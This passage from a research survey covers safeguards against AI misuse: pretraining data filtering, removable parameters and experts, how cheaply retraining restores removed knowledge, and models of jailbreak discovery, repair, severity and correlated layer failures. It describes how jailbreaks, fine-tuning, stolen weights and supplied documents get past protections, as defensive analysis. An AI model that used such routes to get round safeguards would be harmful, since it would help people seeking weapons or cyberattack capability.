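Unlearning requires finding knowledge that is already spread through a model's parameters. If a developer leaves the dangerous material out of the training data instead, the model never learns it, so there is no hidden knowledge for a jailbreak or a little retraining to bring back. But the developer still has to decide which of hundreds of millions of documents the model may learn from, and usually uses a classifier to do so.

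### How filtering works

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. They used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained one model from scratch on the remaining documents and another on the same number of unfiltered examples, and compared the two models' test scores to measure the filter's effect.

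Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP's weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing $((33.7-30.8)/(33.7-25))$. It caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. But the unfiltered model knew little of the weapons-related material, so this was a weak test of how much a filter can remove.

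To choose a classifier, the researchers compared six methods on documents that language models had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules, had the highest F1 score at 0.96, ahead of a small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried it as a second step after the small classifier. A model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test. They ended up using the small classifier alone.

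A training-data filter can fail on unfamiliar inputs just as a live classifier can, but an attacker can't change approach after every block, because the filter runs before the model exists and nobody outside the company sees its decisions. False positives also matter less. Removing a harmless document doesn't leave a user without an answer, and other documents often cover the same material.

Some developers already filter dangerous knowledge out of their training data, though they publish few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the data for its open model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". By contrast, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

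### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and tried to keep them from learning the biology that WMDP covers.

The filter had two stages. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, and a simple text search flagged training documents that contained them. About 92% of documents passed this search. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the corpus. The stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed everything flagged, which was 8.4% of the main corpus. The weaker version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than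 1% of the computation needed for training.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this filtering caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. If that held for the whole corpus, the stricter filter removed nearly 5% of all harmless documents. Few users would tolerate a chatbot that refused harmless queries at that rate, and Anthropic's live system refuses about 0.05% of queries, roughly a hundredth as many.

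O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. They therefore tested the filtered models on 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general abilities showed no apparent loss.

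The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, with up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the lead author writes that these models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training had withstood several hundred steps at best. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

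Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that ten thousand steps of training costs only about $50. They say this is enough to reverse the safeguard, which is a stronger claim than O'Brien and colleagues make about their own result. O'Brien and colleagues do agree that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They think the real obstacle is finding good material to train on, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. But they didn't measure how an attack's success depends on the effort put into its data, so this is untested.

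Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the missing data are easy to get. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, and left out the proteins of viruses. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Further training on the missing sequences, which are public, restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose faster than model size. The largest model was 20 times the size of the 150-million-parameter model but cost at least 30 times as much to restore. The researchers think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, though they didn't test any.

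O'Brien's team also tried to strengthen the protection by training models on false information about biological threats. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to help them guess.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is crude, because an otherwise harmless document may contain a dangerous paragraph. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from scraps of French in its English training documents.

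*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, tests a finer method. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. A classifier marks each token as medical or not. In training, the model normally learns to predict every token $t_k$ from those before it. With a mask $m_k$ that is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for others, the loss becomes

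$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k m_k \ln p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}),$$

so the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no practice at predicting them. In a stricter version, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

The stricter version worked best. With it, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They became slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other subjects.

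Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much text to restore the medical knowledge through retraining as they did for a model that had unlearned it with RMU. For document filtering, they needed only 1.5 times as much. They also found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for proteins, so it isn't clear whether the protection becomes relatively stronger or weaker as models grow.

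When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in label errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, because it removes nearly all the medical text and leaves enough of the rest for a large model to learn from. But the strictest filters made the models worse at everything else.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when that subject was filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that the models learn to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text, which would also explain why their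 filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse all questions on the missing subject, but would struggle to set different rules for topics within it.

### Putting dangerous knowledge where it can be removed

A developer can also train on the dangerous material, try to confine what the model learns from it to a few parameters, and delete those before release. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this by controlling which parameters each training example can change.

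Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, refined the method. They divided a model's parameters into a small removable part $\theta_f$ and the remainder $\theta_r$. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, only the removable part changes. In simplified form, with step size $\eta$, the update is

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_f}\mathcal{L}, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r.$$

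When training on text labelled as safe, the researchers switch off the removable part, so the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled text can update all of the model's parameters. After training, they set the removable part's parameters, $\theta_f$, to zero.

Confining the dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model makes labelling errors less harmful. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and treated Spanish as the dangerous knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the labelled examples have taught the removable part some Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes that part too. With filtering, the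 model learns fully from any document that the filter misses.

They also removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 350 steps of retraining, the same as with a strict data filter. After RMU, it took 50 steps. The method slowed the learning of other subjects by 5% to 6%.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject its own module. If $E_0$ is the main part of a layer and $E_1,\dots,E_4$ are the modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, the layer's output for input $h$ is

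$$E_0(h) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i E_i(h),$$

where the developer sets each $m_i$ to 1 or 0. One training run can therefore supply 16 combinations of subjects, while filtering would need a separate run for each. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering. When half the data had no labels, it worked better. A filtered model then predicted the restricted text as well as an ordinary model with 85% of the training, compared with 60% for the modular one. However, the researchers retrained their models on only about half a million tokens to see whether the knowledge would return, far less than O'Brien's team used.

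Developers who already have a trained model can't use either method without training again from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move the hazardous knowledge after training, in much larger open models of 26 to 35 billion parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers added new experts, trained the model to send hazardous text to them, deleted them, and then applied RMU to the hazardous knowledge that remained. The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP biology before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary further training.

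| Model and method | Original | After removal | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, removable experts | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.5, RMU alone | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2, removable experts | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Intern-S2, RMU alone | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4, removable experts | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 |
| Gemma 4, RMU alone | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

The last column compares two different situations. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back for the further training, to absorb any hazardous knowledge, and then deleted them again. A developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the result doesn't show what would happen if that person retrained the model. Deleting the experts also had less effect than the table suggests. In Intern-S2, it lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, and most of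 the remaining drop came from the RMU clean-up, a kind of unlearning that is easy to reverse.

### Facts and skills

All these methods should work best on knowledge that comes from a small share of the training data. If a few hundred papers describe how a particular mutation affects a virus, a model trained without them probably won't have that information. But a model that is good at programming may be able to find a security flaw even if its training data included nothing about hacking, because it can apply what it learned from ordinary code.

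O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish precise knowledge from tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic text out of the training data sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. When O'Brien's team tested some of these models, the filtered ones were not consistently harder to retrain for harm than unfiltered ones. The team suggests that a tendency doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so removing examples of it does little to prevent it.

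The evidence on hacking is much thinner. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also harming defensive work. Jin and colleagues reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity from 57.6% to 28.2% while its general knowledge hardly changed. That seems to count against the claim that omission suits facts better than skills, but multiple-choice questions test what a model knows about hacking, and a model could fail them and still be able to write an exploit. Roland's team measured only how well their models predicted the text of cybersecurity papers. The claim is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't settle it for hacking.

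Biology also depends on more than facts. O'Brien's team acknowledge that helping with a real biological threat may take abilities that WMDP doesn't test, such as using tools or interpreting images. Removing the facts might leave those abilities intact.

### Looking things up and working things out

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied abstract.

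The same weakness could affect a model with a search tool. The researchers reply that if a model can find the information by searching, so can the user, and the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but a novice with a long project may need help to find dozens of facts, understand them and fit them together, and a filtered model might still be good at that. The experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers supplied the right passage each time.

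A strong enough model might also infer knowledge that its developer left out of the training data. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved as harmless. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might work better as models grow, but only up to a point, after which models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. So far this is speculation. Throughout their experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, and Roland's team found the same up to 5 billion parameters, but frontier models are far larger.

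The protein experiments give some direct but mixed evidence. Models that had not trained on a family of viruses gained little skill with that family from training on others, which is encouraging for anyone trying to restrict data. But when Maiwald and colleagues gave their largest filtered model further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it made up 63% of its original deficit in predicting the effects of viral mutations. An unfiltered model with the same extra training still performed better.

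Rathi and Radford argue that filtering training data would be useful even if models could work out the missing information. A model that has to work out a dangerous method step by step writes down much more reasoning than one that recalls it, so a classifier has more text to check. This helps only if the developer runs the model and can see that reasoning.

### Lost expertise and expensive mistakes

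Filtering also takes the capability away from legitimate experts, and researchers have measured some of this loss. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the general-knowledge questions given to Jin's models, but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in accuracy after biology was removed. Chen and colleagues likewise found that an overly strict weapons filter mainly weakened the model in ordinary chemistry and biology.

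A developer could give experts a separate version that has the dangerous knowledge. With removable parameters, one training run produces both versions. If the developer filters the training data instead, Rathi and Radford suggest training the public model first and then adding the missing material for trusted users, which they expect to cost much less than training a second model from scratch. O'Brien's team propose leaving the knowledge out of the model and giving trusted users access to a database that the model can consult. Each approach would divide access much as Anthropic does between Fable and Mythos, but anyone who jailbroke the public version would get a model that lacks the knowledge.

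Mistakes in filtering pretraining data are hard to fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive and prone to error, with slow feedback. Sangfor can retrain its classifier within a day of confirming a new threat, but a developer who finds after release that its filter missed a whole topic would have to train a new model to get the full benefit of leaving that topic out. This follows from how training works, and none of these experiments measured what it would cost for a frontier model.

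Removing too much is easier to correct than removing too little, because the developer can train the model further on the missing documents. That is a reason to set a strict filter, at least for subjects that few users need. If the filter still misses something, a company that runs its own model can put a classifier in front of the model while training a replacement, but a company that has published the parameters can't recall the copies.

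## How long can each kind of safeguard be expected to hold?

How long a safeguard lasts depends on what the attacker has access to. An attacker with an ordinary account has to get past every layer of protection, while one with a copy of the model's parameters, or weights, has to get past only the safeguards trained into the model.

| Attacker | What still protects the model | Who can repair it, and how fast |
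|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Classifiers, refusals, account bans, and any removal of dangerous knowledge | The developer, within hours to weeks of noticing |
| Approved user with relaxed classifiers | Identity checks, refusals, and monitoring where the developer can see the traffic | The developer, by closing the account |
| Customer who may fine-tune the model | Classifiers, checks on the training data and account bans, but refusals may weaken | The developer, by retraining a classifier or withdrawing the customised model |
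| Holder of the weights | Only refusals, unlearning and data filtering | Nobody, for copies already made |

Classifiers disappear in the last row because they run on the company's servers as software separate from the model. Someone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave the classifiers out, even if the company has published them too. They can also leave out an activation probe, because its parameters are separate from the model's.

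A company that relies on classifiers has usually left the dangerous knowledge in the model, so anyone who stole the weights would get all of it. The classifiers therefore protect that knowledge only as long as the weights stay secret. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its more capable models, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. If the chance of a theft were 2% a year, the chance of at least one theft in five years would be almost 10%.

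If a model is stolen or publicly released, the safeguards that remain depend on how the developer trained it. In the experiments described earlier, a few steps of training removed refusals, and a small amount of retraining restored unlearned knowledge. Models trained on filtered data, however, still scored well below an unfiltered model after 10,000 steps.

Fine-tuning by customers is a less extreme case, because the customised model normally stays on the developer's servers and the classifiers keep running. But even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and it made many of Duan's activation probes less accurate, so a developer would need to retest its probes on each customised model. Anthropic screens customers' training data for harmful material and runs automated tests to check that fine-tuning hasn't made the model more willing to cause harm, with a few exceptions for low-risk uses.

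Some customers don't need a jailbreak. By February 2026, Anthropic had agreed to give one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. It was also willing to serve any number of US officials with security clearances on isolated government networks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security professionals, with fewer requests blocked. For all these users, the protection lasts only while the right person controls the account. If each of 10,000 exempt accounts had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, about ten would be stolen that year. Anthropic pays outside firms to search the dark web for leaked access keys, especially from organisations with exemptions.

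### How much of the time is the system open?

For ordinary users, the developer can keep repairing the classifier while attackers keep searching for new ways past it. Suppose attackers need $F$ days to find a working jailbreak, and the developer then needs $R$ days to discover and repair it. The attackers then start again. Each cycle lasts $F + R$ days, and the system is open for $R$ of them, so the share of time it is open is

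$$\frac{R}{F+R}.$$

With $R = 3$ and $F = 30$, the system is open 9% of the time. If attackers improve and need only 10 days, it is open 23% of the time, even though the developer works as fast as before. If the times vary from one cycle to the next, the formula still works with their averages.

The average repair time can be misleading because a few jailbreaks that go unnoticed for a long time can dominate it. Suppose the developer repairs nine out of ten jailbreaks in 3 days, but the tenth goes unnoticed for 180 days. The average is then 20.7 days, and with $F = 30$ the system is open 41% of the time. A developer who looked only at the jailbreaks it had caught quickly would calculate 9%.

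Finding jailbreaks quickly is therefore as important as retraining quickly. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to search past conversations for jailbreaks using powerful classifiers. By February 2026, it had made this a lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. It was relying on a bounty programme and on firms that looked for jailbreaks on sale. The programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month and paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Neither the programme nor the firms are likely to find a jailbreak that one group keeps to itself. The self-assessment system that Anthropic described in October may help, since it checks conversations after Claude has answered.

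The formula also treats all attackers as one. Suppose ten attackers search independently, each needs 30 days on average to find a jailbreak, and each is equally likely to succeed on any given day. One of them will find a jailbreak after about 3 days on average. If they share it and the developer takes 3 days to repair it, the system is open to all ten half the time. If they keep their jailbreaks secret and the developer has to repair each one separately, each attacker has access 9% of the time, but at least one of them has access 61% of the time. Sharing gives each attacker much more access, although it also makes the jailbreak easier for the developer to find.

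Some harmful projects take longer than a single jailbreak lasts. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a project needs 30 days of access and each jailbreak lasts 3 days, an attacker would need ten in succession. With $F = 30$, that would take 330 days, and some attackers would give up. But a single jailbreak that goes unnoticed for 180 days would be enough to finish the project.

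When a single answer is enough to cause harm, the number of openings matters more than their length. Doubling $F$ to 60 days and halving $R$ to 1.5 days both reduce the open share from 9% to just under 5%. But doubling $F$ cuts the number of openings from about 11 a year to about 6, while halving $R$ raises it slightly, to about 12. Fast repair protects much better against long projects than against a single dangerous answer. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know whether a non-expert could get enough help in one session, for example by asking for a detailed plan and then following it alone.

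### How serious is each jailbreak?

The calculation above counts a jailbreak that reveals a routine security fix the same as one that unlocks a whole class of attacks. On 30 June 2026, after the dispute with the US government over Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a common scale for telling them apart, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four things:

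- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

A more detailed draft followed in July. The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity level. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak exposes an unknown flaw in widely used software or is unlikely to be fixed soon, but they can't lower it. Anthropic calls this version an early draft and has invited criticism.

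Anthropic intends each severity level for jailbreaks to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, a level 4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a level 1, so one day of exposure to a level 4 would be as bad as about four months of exposure to a level 1. A developer should therefore fix the most severe jailbreaks first, even if this leaves many minor ones open. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

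A jailbreak's level can change while the developer is still working on it. If someone publishes the technique, its discoverability rises. If other companies release models that can do the same things, its capability gain falls.

Scoring discoverability this way can understate the danger of a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find. Such a jailbreak gets a zero, which makes sense if a trusted researcher found it and told only the developer. But a state's hackers might do the same work and keep the result secret for years. The low score would accurately reflect how few people have the technique, though those people could be unusually dangerous, and the developer would be unlikely to learn of it. Reviewers could raise the level for this reason, but only if they knew about the jailbreak.

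### Are jailbreaks getting harder to find?

The best public figures on attackers' effort come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

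That is a large improvement, but the two times cover somewhat different work. The experts used an already public attack on the first system and had to invent one for the second, so part of the gain may come from blocking known attacks. But the institute's attackers were also improving, which would make the 40-fold figure an underestimate of how much the safeguards had improved.

The experts eventually broke every system the institute had tested. Seven hours of expert work is also short compared with the repair times above. If an expert needs one working day to find each jailbreak and the developer needs three days to repair it, the expert would have access 75% of the time. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since each repair may make the next search harder, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. But the estimate suggests that current safeguards can't keep out a skilled,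 persistent attacker for long without other measures such as account bans.

Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, describes a model on which jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. It also compares recent models from different companies, some of which took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours. An attacker who needs something that several models can provide will choose one that takes 30 minutes, so a company's strong safeguards may not delay that attacker at all. According to a summary of the talk, models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break.

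Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to smarter models. Data from a public attack competition support this view, since a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A smarter model can still be easy to jailbreak if its developer hasn't worked to protect it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (June 2026) how quickly someone had got past the model's cybersecurity restrictions. This doesn't show that the trend has reversed. Anthropic classed the known bypasses as minor, whereas the institute's experts keep going until they have a universal jailbreak. The institute's two main tests were also about biology rather than cybersecurity.

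So the measured trend is towards stronger safeguards, at least in biology and at the companies that invested most. But the institute compared different systems, so its results don't show whether a single classifier weakens with age. To find that out, someone would have to leave a classifier unchanged and measure again, months later, how much effort it takes to bypass.

A safeguard can be useful even if it holds only temporarily. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Outside estimates put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If that gap persists, a safeguard that delays misuse of a particular ability for half a year has provided much of its possible benefit, because attackers can then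 get similar help from an open model. By then, the developer will probably have released a stronger model that needs its own safeguards.

### Planning for safeguards to fail

A developer that expects its safeguards to weaken can say so in its safety case for releasing the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from those that rely on measures to control those abilities. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer can make only the second kind of case.

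*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each person gets over time. Banning red teamers would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. A separate red team measures that time.

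The next step converts the delay into risk. Let $a$ be the number of attempts by novices in a year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ the distribution of how long novices keep trying, and $p(t)$ the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The expected damage per year is

$$aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Safeguards change $p(t)$ by making the same progress take longer. If a novice makes $Q$ requests a day and needs extra time $E(r)$ to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests, then

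$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Suppose a project needs 60 answers and a novice can use two a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 70 days. If 40% of novices would persist for 30 days but only 10% for 70, and nobody succeeds without all the answers, the safeguards prevent three quarters of the harm. The developer also estimates how much harm would occur without the AI and subtracts it to find how much the AI adds.

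These estimates hold only until someone finds a better jailbreak. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps red teaming after release and lets the red team use any jailbreaks that criminals could find or buy. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure in which a universal jailbreak appears, nobody can fix it, and the model becomes as helpful to attackers as if it had no safeguards. Risk rises gradually because novices still need time to complete their projects. In the example, risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a developer that restricts access within one month acts well before that point.

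The three-month figure comes from illustrative numbers, and the researchers call the one-month limit arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, though a famous one might. Most importantly, the one-month limit starts when the developer identifies the problem. If attackers use a jailbreak secretly for ten weeks and the developer then takes a month to respond, more than three months have passed. Continuous red teaming makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

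Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this method doesn't suit attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, because the developer wouldn't have time to react. It also wouldn't work for a model whose weights are public, since the developer can't restrict access to copies people already have. Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 for 19 days in June because it still controlled every copy available to the public.

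### When layers fail together

Anthropic combines several safeguards, as does Clymer's hypothetical developer, an approach called defence in depth. Refusal training and classifiers make jailbreaks harder to find, and monitoring and bounties help developers fix them sooner. Data filtering can reduce what an attacker gets even if the other safeguards fail.

The benefit of a second layer depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If two layers each miss a share $m$ of attacks and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

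$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two layers each miss $m = 5\%$ of attacks and their misses are uncorrelated, 0.25% of attacks get through both. That rises to 2.6%, about ten times as many, if the correlation is 0.5. Two layers are still better than one, but multiplying their miss rates greatly overstates their protection when the misses are correlated.

Adding more layers of the same kind may help very little. If 1% of attacks are disguised in a way that none of a developer's classifiers can detect, ten more classifiers with the same limitation will miss them too. A developer gains more from layers that rely on different information, such as the text of a request, the customer's identity and the pattern of requests over several weeks.

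A single attack can get past several checks. According to Anthropic, testers from the US and UK government institutes built a universal jailbreak that evaded its standard detection methods, and the company redesigned its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. A redesign probably takes longer than retraining a classifier, so a weakness shared by several checks can let more attacks through and stay open longer.

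A layer also gives no protection while it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Red teaming the public product would not have revealed this, because the classifiers worked there. In the terms used above, $F$ was zero for any contractor with harmful intentions, and $R$ was about eleven months.

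Exemptions and stolen weights also remove several layers at once. Someone with stolen weights avoids the classifiers, account bans and monitoring, even if these fail independently for ordinary users. A developer therefore has to estimate the chance of theft separately, along with how much harm the model could do with only the safeguards built into its weights. It can't estimate the risk from theft by multiplying the miss rates of the layers that theft bypasses.
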